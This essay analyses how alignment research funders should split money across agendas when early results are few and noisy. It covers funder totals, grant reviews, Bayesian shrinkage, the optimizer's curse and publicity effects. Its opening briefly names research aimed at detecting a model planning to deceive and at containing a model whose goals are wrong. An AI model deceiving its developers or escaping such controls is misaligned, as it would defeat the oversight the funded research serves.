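# Allocating alignment research funding when early results are noisy

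## The decision, the funders and the money in 2026

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable than the people supervising them. It is part of AI safety, which also includes computer security, public policy and the training of new researchers. Companies that build large models do some of the work. Universities and nonprofits do much of the rest, often on grants. The funders who award these grants had several times more money to give in 2026 than in 2024.

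Researchers disagree about which methods will work, so the field has split into agendas, lines of alignment research that each share a method and a theory of how it would make AI safer. Several teams usually pursue each agenda. Interpretability researchers try to work out which internal patterns in a trained network carry which concepts, so that someone could notice a model planning to deceive before it acts. Work on scalable oversight aims to help people supervise systems whose output they cannot check unaided. In debate, a well-known form of scalable oversight, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Alignment theorists use mathematics to study agents in general, for instance when a system would let people correct it or switch it off (corrigibility). Other researchers work on a model's character. They write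 out how they want it to behave and why, then train it on documents and examples of that behaviour, hoping the character will carry over into situations nobody foresaw.

Some funders choose between agendas openly. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran separate calls in 2026 for interpretability and for the safety of systems with many interacting AI agents, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. A small fund at the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure supports only corrigibility research; its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Other funders pick teams, but a very large grant to one team is also a decision about an agenda. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that helped found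 the AI control agenda, which is research on how to stop a model doing damage even if its goals are wrong.

### Who decides, and how much they give

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest grantmaker in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. A single grant for a new alignment organisation named Resolution was worth $160 million, nearly as much as the 2024 total.

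Coefficient Giving's staff also now spend less time investigating each grant, and a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who looked into it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient is moving faster mainly because its leaders think AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, and because they expect a wave of new philanthropic money and want organisations to be ready for it. They also say staff time is the main limit on their work. The changes are defensible, but they mean that more money now depends on a grantmaker's early impression of an agenda, with less checking, than in 2024.

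The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far greater wealth and a much shorter record. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing reported by The New York Times and relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started that year with about $14 million on hand. It granted about $41 million across all causes in 2025, none of which Manifund counts as AI safety. In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion, as Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. By early December it had approved commitments of that size within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

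Little of that billion is visibly for alignment. The Foundation also pays for disease research and civil society, and its "AI resilience" programme covers model safety, AI's effects on young people, and defence against biological and cyber attacks. In June the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. It has no application route for safety researchers.

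Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, so much of the money it directs is other people's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn started funding in 2019, pools the judgements of part-time evaluators, twelve of them in 2026. Its main round that year recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than double the top of its forecast of $14 million to $28 million. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, works similarly and hopes to run a round every month. It expected to grant $15 million to $25 million in its first round, and later raised that estimate to about $45 million.

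The table gives the larger funders' totals. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168M | $351M | over $1B | Its own, for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimates, for AI safety only |
| Longview Philanthropy | under $30M | over $60M | $200M | A staff member's post for 2025, which also implies the 2024 figure; for 2026, a hiring page since taken down |
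| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $41M | $35M | $64M | Its own |
| Lightcone Commons | none | none | $45M | Its own forecast for the first round |
| Macroscopic | – | $30M | up to $100M | Its own ceiling for 2026, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | $100M | Its own target, from a job posting |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | about $15M | $40M | An outside estimate for 2025; private communications with Manifund for 2026 |
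| Schmidt Sciences | – | $10M | $20M | Its own for 2025; Manifund's estimate for 2026 |

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Manifund reports $409 million for Coefficient's 2025 giving, while Coefficient itself reported $351 million. Manifund's figure is different because it adds up the public grant lists of two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Those lists also omit some of the largest recent grants, including the one to Resolution. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund's own grant database shows $25 million in 2026, compared with $40 million in the bulletin.

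Funding from everyone in the bulletin, including small funders, totals roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some dollars counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient's share falls from about 72% to 54%. This makes funding decisions only partly more independent, because evaluators differ between funds but a good deal of the money comes from Moskovitz. Besides funding Coefficient, he supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

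Not all of the money goes to alignment research. Astralis, for example, concentrates on governance and on building the field in Asia and Europe, and Macroscopic lists AI misuse and AI welfare among its interests. Manifund does not break its totals down by agenda, so a funder who wants to know how much interpretability or debate already receives has to go through the grants one by one.

Government programmes are small compared with private funding. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Awards in its second cycle are about $1.5 million each over one year.

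The laboratories' own budgets are the largest gap in this picture. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Manifund's table tracks grants and omits this spending. An outside funder therefore has to guess how much a laboratory already spends on an agenda before judging what a grant would add.

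### What Anthropic's listing may bring

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (AsiaOne, 2026). The shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 on 20 November, according to *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026). The pledge is worth about $150 billion at the opening price and $119 billion at the 20 November close.

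The company has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued the 5% at $100 billion, assuming that Anthropic would reach $2 trillion at its listing. Anthropic listed at a lower value, and 5% of the 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the offering was worth about $56 billion at the offer price.

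Employees are the third source. About half of them take part in a scheme under which Anthropic matches their donations, and early hires could get three dollars from the company for each one they gave. Most cannot give much yet, because lock-up agreements bar them from selling or donating the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. MarketWatch took the release schedule from the prospectus:

| Date | Shares that become eligible for sale |
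|---|---|
| First day of trading | up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

Further releases follow later in the year. Even with permission to sell, the money may not reach recipients soon, because many donors put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that earns the tax deduction at once and lets the donor choose recipients later. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complains that money is piling up in these accounts. Private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets each year, but donor-advised funds are exempt, and so is the OpenAI Foundation, which is not a private foundation. If the rule applied to the OpenAI Foundation, it would have to give away more than $8 billion a year from its $167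 billion endowment.

Nobody knows how much of this will reach alignment research. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) gives an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, but that covers every cause from vaccines to animal welfare. The only worked example Anthropic has given of what its fund might do is help workers displaced by AI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, offers one commentator's guess that 17% of the founders' stake will go to good AI safety work. The 80% pledge implies a stake of about $140 billion, which would make that share about $24 billion. The guess counts only work the writer considers good, and the writer expects most donations from Anthropic's shareholders to pay for inoffensive research of a kind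 that AI companies were already doing.

One per cent of the founders' pledge is $1.1 billion, about what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Even if the founders give slowly and mostly to other causes, the money for alignment could double again by 2027 or 2028, while most agendas produce only a handful of new published results.

### The problem in plain terms

A funder has a budget and several agendas to spend it on. Each agenda has a promise, meaning how much it would reduce risk for a given amount of money, and the funder does not know what that promise is. Each also has diminishing returns: the first million dollars hires the people best suited to the work, and later millions buy less. The funder wants the split that does the most good in expectation. In symbols, it chooses amounts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on that add up to the budget, so as to make the expected value of

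*p*₁ · *g*(*x*₁) + *p*₂ · *g*(*x*₂) + …

as large as possible. Here *p* is an agenda's promise, and *g* is a curve that rises with money but flattens as it goes. Money from other funders pushes an agenda along the same curve, which is why a funder needs to know what everyone else is giving.

If the funder knew every *p* and the shape of *g*, it could calculate each agenda's marginal return, the good done by the next dollar, and keep moving money from agendas with low marginal returns to those with high ones. Three things prevent this.

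- **Few results.** When an agenda has two or three published findings, luck can account for much of its apparent lead over the others.
- **Publicity.** Striking findings reach funders first and most often, so the results a funder happens to know about flatter the agendas that produced them.
- **Diminishing returns.** The most promising agenda can still be the wrong place for the next dollar if other funders have already given it most of what it can use.

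In this invented example, a funder has $30 million to commit this year and is considering three agendas, A, B and C. Outsiders judge an agenda by its early results, meaning its first few published findings. The funder's staff have scored each early result from 0 to 10 for how much it seems to advance safety. Agendas the funder followed in the past averaged 5.

| | Early results | Average score | Press and online attention | Money from other funders this year |
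|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 2 | 9 | Heavy, nearly all for one result | $40M |
| Agenda B | 6 | 8 | Slight | $10M |
| Agenda C | 1 | 6 | None | $2M |

A scores one point higher than B, so a funder who goes by score alone will favour A. That may be right, but the lead rests on two findings, one of them very well known, and A already receives four times as much money as B.

The funder's problem is similar to an investor's choice between funds with short records, which economists have studied closely. But an investor can look up a fund's price at any time and, on selling, learns exactly what the choice earned. An alignment funder never gets an equivalent figure. It can count papers and citations, or note that a laboratory has adopted a technique, but none of these measures a reduction in risk. If no disaster happens, nobody can tell how much of the credit belongs to agenda B, or whether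 the danger was ever as great as the funder feared.

Coefficient Giving calls its own dollar totals a proxy for the number of opportunities its staff are excited about. The totals therefore reflect the staff's opinion at the time of the grant. Investments in for-profit AI companies can have a market price, but when Coefficient makes them, it donates the equity by default to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its policy grants stay independent of any financial interest.

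## Turning a few early results into an estimate

The invented funder's staff have scored nine early results across agendas A, B and C. Before averaging the scores, the funder has to decide which results to count, because a research team can call almost anything it produces a result. Five kinds of evidence are available, and they arrive at different times.

| Evidence | When it arrives | What it misses |
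|---|---|---|
| Papers | Within months of the work | Failed experiments, and whether a finding is true or matters for safety |
| Replications by another team | A year or more later, if anyone tries | Whether a true finding is useful |
| Use by AI laboratories or governments | Often years later | Private use, and theory that pays off late |
| Expert ratings of finished work | Whenever the funder pays for them | Faults and merits that the experts all overlook |
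| Forecasts written before the grant | On the date set in the forecast | Benefits nobody thought to forecast |

Use by a laboratory sounds like the best of these, since the laboratory has to commit resources to it. FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, tried to measure this in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*. For each of 18 open AI safety proposals, it asked whether a named outside body would commit significant resources to a publicly documented action based on the project's new work by the end of 2028. Passing citations and social media attention did not count. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, the test was whether two leading laboratories or government safety institutes would document its tools in official evaluations. The forecaster gave this a 21% chance with no grant and 31% with the full $1.96 million requested. Comparing the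 two helps separate what the money would add from what the project would achieve anyway.

The chances are low partly because laboratories rarely name the tools they use. In its rationale for the Transluce forecast, FutureSearch notes that many laboratories and institutes already use Transluce's tools privately. A funder who waits for documented use will therefore undercount how often research is used, most of all for theory. None of the 18 forecasts comes due before the end of 2028, so nobody yet knows how accurate they are.

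In the running example, the funder counts a finding only if the team has released the code and data an outsider would need to check it. Agenda A keeps only the famous one of its two results, which the staff scored 10. Agenda B keeps four of its six and loses two that scored 10 each, so its average falls from 8 to 7. Agenda C loses its only result. (A more lenient funder could keep the excluded results and treat them as noisier.) The funder then divides every score by 5, so that the average past agenda scores 1.0. A now has one result of 2.0, B has four averaging 1.4, and C has none.

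### Checking what old grants produced

A funder has to review its old grants, including the forgotten ones, to know what an average agenda achieves. Nuño Sempere tried to do this as an outsider in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants to people working on AI safety or on reducing other risks to humanity's future. Sempere looked at 23 grants from two of its rounds, at least two years after the awards, and searched Google and two online forums for what each grantee had done.

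| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six obscure grants all did too, the rate rises to 74%. Measured in dollars, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%. Excluding the six gives a rate of 65%, which is probably too high because grantees who fail have less to put online. But grantees with little online have not necessarily failed. When Sempere followed up on some of these grantees, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

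The grades are one person's quick judgements, and Sempere left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Even when a grant clearly succeeds, its value can remain uncertain. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere graded the grant more successful than expected but noted that its real value depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors or change society more broadly, which is hard to measure.

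Asking the grantees helps only if they answer. Many recipients had not replied when the organiser of another grants programme published *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, and a good number said the request had gone to their spam folders.

### How accurate are funders' own forecasts?

Once a funder knows how a grant turned out, it can easily decide that this result was the aim all along. Writing forecasts beforehand prevents that, and also lets the funder measure how well it can tell good grants from bad ones. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, on grants ranging from hen welfare to vaccine trials. They had marked 743 of these as true or false, and another 487 were overdue for scoring.

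The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. A forecaster who always answered 68% or 32%, and whose probabilities matched how often the events occurred, would score about the same.

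The staff's probabilities were about right on average, but predictions made with over 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. Prieto fitted a line to the whole set and found a slope between 0.77 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect and anything lower means overconfidence. The staff were weaker at telling one case from another. Their resolution, which measures this, was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, so their forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in outcomes. That figure may be too high, because the person who made a forecast usually scored it too. Prieto suggests that more time per forecast might help, since staff produced most of them in seconds or minutes.

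Funders also make forecasts that they cannot score on time. The charity evaluator GiveWell predicted in January 2022 that its estimate of a safe-water programme's cost-effectiveness would probably reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then it had too little new data to update the estimate (GiveWell 2024). GiveWell made 660 grant forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and 198 of them had results when it reviewed them. An alignment funder can partly avoid this problem by forecasting events that outsiders can see, such as a replication by a named date.

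### The seed grant to Timaeus

Manifund judges its programme differently. It gives budgets to experts, called regrantors, who fund projects they know about. In 2023 four of them gave $143,000 to a project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. The project grew into an organisation named Timaeus, which announced in June 2026 that it was merging into Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million grant.

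Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus's early donors as if they had bought shares in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. This gives a 53-fold return, so the $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regrantors had been given to spend since the programme began. In its appeal for the next round, Manifund (2026) argues that because a few very successful grants produce most of the value of giving, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program".

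The calculation depends on generous assumptions. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit for Resolution's grant, the stake is worth less than the programme's budget. The calculation also leaves out dilution, which reduces the fraction that earlier investors own each time a startup sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each year's funding round, the 2026 stake would be worth about $3.9 million.

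A bigger difficulty is that the return consists of another funder's money, committed before Resolution had done much. Manifund's Jesse Richardson used a better measure for the seed grant to Timaeus in an earlier review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025). He took success to mean finding out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. He concluded with low confidence that the field was worth pursuing, and pointed to numerous papers and to talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He also thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding without Manifund, so the seed grant mainly let the team start some months sooner.

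The grant was probably a good one. But Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects, and we can't learn much about the other 200 from one success picked because it turned out so well. Sempere's method is more informative because he looked at every grant in two rounds except the five he had to exclude.

### The shrinkage formula

Once the funder has chosen which results to count, it needs to combine them with its prior, which is what it believed about an agenda before seeing any results. The standard method assumes that promise is normally distributed across agendas, with mean *m* and standard deviation τ. Each result equals the agenda's promise *p* plus noise, which is anything that makes a result look better or worse than the agenda deserves, such as luck, a bug, a model that happened to suit the method or a generous score. The noise is also normally distributed,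 with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and is independent across results.

If an agenda has *n* results with average *r*, the noise in that average has variance σ²/*n*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any particular promise *p* is then proportional to

exp(−(*p* − *m*)² / 2τ²) × exp(−*n*(*r* − *p*)² / 2σ²)

The first factor comes from the prior and the second from the results. Their product is another bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

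(*p* − *m*) / τ² = *n*(*r* − *p*) / σ²

and solving for *p* gives the funder's estimate:

*p* = *w* · *r* + (1 − *w*) · *m*,  where *w* = *n*τ² / (*n*τ² + σ²)

Shrinkage moves the estimate from the average result back towards the prior, and moves it further when there are few results (small *n*) or the results are noisy (large σ).

In the running example, *m* is 1.0, τ is 0.3 and σ is 0.6. The estimates can be worked out by hand because the prior counts for as much as σ²/τ² extra results, each equal to the prior mean. Here that is 0.36/0.09, or four results of 1.0. Agenda A has one real result of 2.0 and these four imaginary ones, so its estimate is their average, 1.2. Agenda B has four real results averaging 1.4 and the same four imaginary ones, so its estimate is also 1.2. Agenda C has no real results, so its estimate stays at 1.0.

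A no longer leads B, although A's result was much more impressive. C is also closer to the others than it was in the raw scores. C's lack of a usable result is not evidence against it, so a funder would be wrong to score it at zero.

### When several results share one mistake

The formula treats B's four results as four separate pieces of evidence. Suppose they all come from one team, which used the same code and the same two models throughout. A flaw in the code would then inflate all four. If the noise in any two results has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

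(σ²/*n*) · (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

which is the variance that *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent results would have. With four results and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 4/2.5, or 1.6 results. B's estimate falls to about 1.11.

| | Results counted | Average result | Weight on results | Estimate | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 1 | 2.0 | 20% | 1.20 | 0.27 |
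| Agenda B, independent results | 4 | 1.4 | 50% | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| Agenda B, one team | 1.6 | 1.4 | 29% | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Agenda C | 0 | – | 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 |

More papers from the same team would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of results never exceeds two, no matter how many the team publishes, and B's estimate never exceeds 1.13 if the average stays at 1.4. The funder would learn more from a single result by a second team using its own code than from another dozen by the first.

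### Why the best-looking agenda disappoints

Funders pick the agendas with the best early results, which introduces its own bias. Smith and Winkler analysed this problem for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to rank first when luck has raised its estimate. This is the winner's curse applied to choosing between options.

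Suppose ten agendas are equally good, each with a true promise of 1.0, and each has one result with noise of 0.6. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking agenda will show about 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.54, or 1.92, and its lead will be entirely luck. With three agendas the figure is 1.51, and with thirty it is 2.23. Agenda A's 2.0 looks less remarkable given that there is about a 39% chance that at least one of ten identical agendas will score that high.

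The optimizer's curse weakens as the real differences between options grow, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. After a reader spotted an error in their simulation, their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gave new figures for a choice between three options. The gaps between options and the disappointment are both measured in standard deviations of the noise.

| Gap between one option and the next | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment, as first published | Corrected |
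|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

In the running example, agendas typically differ by 0.3 and the noise is 0.6, twice as large. At about that ratio, a funder choosing between three agendas on one result each would pick the best a little over half the time. The chosen agenda would fall short of its early result by nearly as much, on average, as if all three were equally good.

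Agendas with few results benefit most from the curse. A single result is twice as noisy as an average of four, so if all agendas are equally good, those with one result will tend to fill both the bottom of the ranking and the top, which is usually the only part the funder looks at.

Shrinkage corrects for this if the prior is right. If the funder draws ten agendas from its own prior and gives each one result, the best result will average 2.03, while the agenda behind it will have an average promise of 1.21. Giving the 2.03 result a 20% weight against the prior also produces 1.21, so the funder doesn't need to deduct more for having picked the best result. When every agenda has the same number of results, shrinkage narrows the gaps between them without changing their order, which still affects how much more the funder gives the leader. The correction fails if teams publish only their best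 experiments, because the noise then no longer averages zero. Publicised findings also tend to replicate less well and need a separate discount.

### Breakthroughs and freak results

Many research funders would reject the bell curve. They think the value of research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few agendas are worth far more than the rest and justify the whole budget. Manifund calls this hits-based giving. If they are right, a rule that discards 80% of every surprising result will discard the breakthrough along with the flukes.

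Ordinary shrinkage can pull an exceptional result too far toward the group average. Statisticians call this the Clemente problem, after the baseball player Roberto Clemente. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) revisits a well-known data set on 18 batters in the 1970 season, in which each player's first 45 at-bats are used to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. Clemente averaged 0.400 in his first 45, against a group average of 0.265. Ordinary shrinkage predicted that he would hit 0.290 for the rest of the season, and he hit 0.346.

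Pericchi and Perez replaced the bell curve with a Cauchy prior, in which extreme values are much more common. This raised the prediction for Clemente to 0.314 and cut the squared error across all 18 players by 5%. But the Cauchy prior did worse than ordinary shrinkage for Howard and Johnstone, who also started well, at 0.356 and 0.333, and then dropped to 0.276 and 0.222. The choice of prior mattered far less than the decision to shrink at all. Compared with ordinary shrinkage, predicting 0.265 for every player produced only 13% more error, while trusting each player's early average produced three and a half times as much.

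Similar evidence comes from technology companies, which test thousands of small product changes on their users. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) describe data from Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a few outlying ideas produced a large share of the total improvement. They explain that a firm in this setting should shrink ordinary results heavily and outliers very little, because an outlier is more likely to reflect a real effect than luck.

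That advice depends on knowing how large the noise can get. A typical Bing test randomly assigns about 20 million users, so the noise closely follows a bell curve and almost never produces a huge result. A batter's luck over 45 attempts is also easy to calculate. Alignment results have no such guarantee, because a coding error, a test that leaked into the training data or a model too small to be relevant can produce an apparent effect as large as any breakthrough.

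Two variations on the running example show how much this matters. In the first, "breakthroughs possible", 19 agendas in 20 follow the original prior, but the promise of the twentieth varies five times as widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5. In the second, "freak errors possible", all agendas follow the original prior, but one result in 20 has five times the usual noise, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The table gives the estimate for an agenda with a single result.

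| Single result | Bell curves only | Breakthroughs possible | Freak errors possible | Both possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.01 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 4.0 | 1.60 | 3.56 | 1.03 | 1.92 |

Agenda A's estimate barely changes because its result of 2.0 is not extreme enough to suggest either a breakthrough or a freak error. For a result of 4.0, the estimate ranges from 3.56 if only breakthroughs are possible to 1.03 if only freak errors are. A funder who suspects freak errors should think less of an agenda after a result of 4.0 than after one of 2.0, because the larger result is almost certainly wrong. If both are possible, the agenda has about a 37% chance of being a breakthrough, and the estimate of 1.92 averages two very different cases.

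The objection holds for extreme results if the funder has reason to trust them, but it doesn't support funding A on its present record. A funder also can't account for heavy tails by widening a normal prior. A normal prior with the same total spread as the "breakthroughs possible" case would raise the estimate for a result of 2.0 to 1.35, which is too high, and the estimate for a result of 4.0 only to 2.06, which is too low.

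The best way to tell a breakthrough from a freak error is to get a second result from a fully independent team, since two large errors in the same direction are unlikely. A funder can decide later whether to pay for one. A funder who believes in heavy tails also needs a scoring scale with no upper limit. In the running example, staff give a score out of 10 and divide it by 5, so the result can never exceed 2.0 and they could not record a breakthrough.

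The same doubt applies to Timaeus. The 53-fold return is an outlier, but grant sizes are heavy-tailed, and Resolution's grant is the largest Coefficient has made for AI safety. The return could be large because the agenda is exceptional or because one funder made one exceptional decision, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

### Where τ and σ come from

The calculation depends on σ and τ, which the funder has to estimate from older agendas. To estimate σ, it measures how far results from different teams within the same agenda scatter around their average. To estimate τ, it measures how far the averages of agendas with many results differ from one another, then subtracts the variance due to noise. For example, if past agendas have ten independent results each and their averages have a standard deviation of 0.355, the variance of those averages is 0.126. With σ = 0.6, noise accounts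 for 0.36/10, or 0.036, of that variance. This leaves 0.09, so τ is 0.3.

Azevedo and colleagues describe a method that avoids estimating the two separately. A firm randomly splits each experiment into two halves and sees how well one half predicts the other. A funder could similarly take two early results from each past agenda, produced by different teams, and fit a line that predicts one from the other. The slope is the weight to give a single result, which would be 0.2 in the running example. If the two results come from the same team, shared mistakes will make the slope too steep.

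Either method needs more history than alignment research has. With 20 past agendas, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.23, so a true weight of 0.2 could easily appear as zero or as 0.6. Cutting the error to 0.05 would take nearly 400 agendas. Hierarchical models, which estimate the prior and all the agendas together, include this uncertainty in the final estimate. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler also used this kind of model. Such models still cannot make up for missing data, so the funder will have to use data from neighbouring fields or its own judgement.

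Past agendas are also a biased sample because abandoned ones leave few results behind, much like the six grants that Sempere could not trace. If the funder omits abandoned agendas, its prior mean will be too high and its τ probably too low.

It is therefore worth recalculating the estimates with different values. Only the ratio of τ to σ matters.

| τ divided by σ | Agenda A | Agenda B, independent results | Agenda B, one team | Agenda C |
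|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (agendas differ little, or results are very noisy) | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (the running example) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 (agendas differ a lot, or results are reliable) | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

A and B tie only when the ratio is exactly one half. A leads at higher ratios, by 0.18 when the ratio is 1. B leads at lower ratios, but only slightly, because all the estimates are then close to the prior. If B's results come from one team, A leads in every row.

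The prior mean matters most for C, because it is C's entire estimate. If the funder compares the three with a more successful group of past agendas and sets the mean at 1.2, C rises by the full 0.2, to 1.2, while A rises to 1.36 and B to 1.30. With a mean of 0.8, C drops to 0.8, A to 1.04 and B to 1.10. Choosing which past agendas to compare with C therefore deserves at least as much staff time as scoring A's famous result.

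## Discounting results that attract publicity

Nearly all the press coverage of agenda A was about one result, the one that scored 10. Publicity can mislead a funder in two ways. Journalists and other researchers pick out surprising results, and luck makes a result more likely to be surprising. Donors also give to what they have heard of, regardless of what the result is worth.

Funders should correct separately for luck and for the attention a result attracts. If luck inflated the result, the funder should lower its estimate of the agenda's promise. If attention has drawn in other donors, the agenda is as promising as before, but the next dollar given to it does less good, even if the result is true.

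### Attention moves money by itself

To isolate the effect of attention, a researcher needs to compare things that are about equally good but not equally famous. *WSJ Category Kings* (Kaniel and Parham, 2017) does this with mutual funds. Every quarter since 1994, the Wall Street Journal has printed "Category Kings" tables, which list the ten funds in each investment style with the highest returns over the past 12 months. The paper compares funds just inside the top ten with funds just outside it. Funds in tenth and eleventh place differ by only about 0.6 percentage points of return, and their order is partly due to chance. A fund that starts the last day of the ranking period in tenth place has more than a 25% chance of ending the day off the list.

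In the next quarter, the flow of new money into tenth-placed funds was 2.2 percentage points, or 31%, higher than into eleventh-placed funds. This was about seven times the extra flow that better returns normally bring. The tables contained no news, since anyone could have worked out the rankings from public data. Investors were responding to the prominence of the list. In a column on the study, *Media attention and investment decisions*, Kaniel and Parham add that the Journal printed similar rankings in its back pages in other months, and those produced no jump.

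Reuter (2014), in *Discussion of "WSJ Category Kings"*, found the design largely convincing but raised two problems. Kaniel and Parham used a different fund database from the Journal's, so they may have misidentified some eleventh-placed funds. Some funds that missed the quarterly list appeared in a monthly one soon afterwards. Both problems would tend to reduce the measured difference between listed and unlisted funds, so they are unlikely to have created the effect.

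Evidence on how the funds performed later is mixed. Zhang's master's thesis, *Uneasy lies the head that wears a crown* (2016), used the same cutoff and found that a 10% unexpected inflow lowered a fund's alpha, its return after allowing for risk, by 0.95 percentage points in the following quarter. A place on the list brought 2.4 points of extra inflow, so it would have lowered a fund's return by about 0.2 points. But Reuter and Zitzewitz (2015), in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, studied funds just above and below the cutoffs for Morningstar's star ratings and found little evidence that extra money reduces returns. Either way, the money went to funds that were no better than those just off the list.

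For fund managers, a place in the top ten is worth almost $1.5 million in extra fees, according to Simon Business School's *Are Investment Portfolios Influenced by Media Attention?* (2016). Managers close to tenth place a month before the deadline made more unusual bets, risking worse returns for a better chance of making the list. Alignment researchers who depend on grants have a similar reason to prefer a striking demonstration to a careful test.

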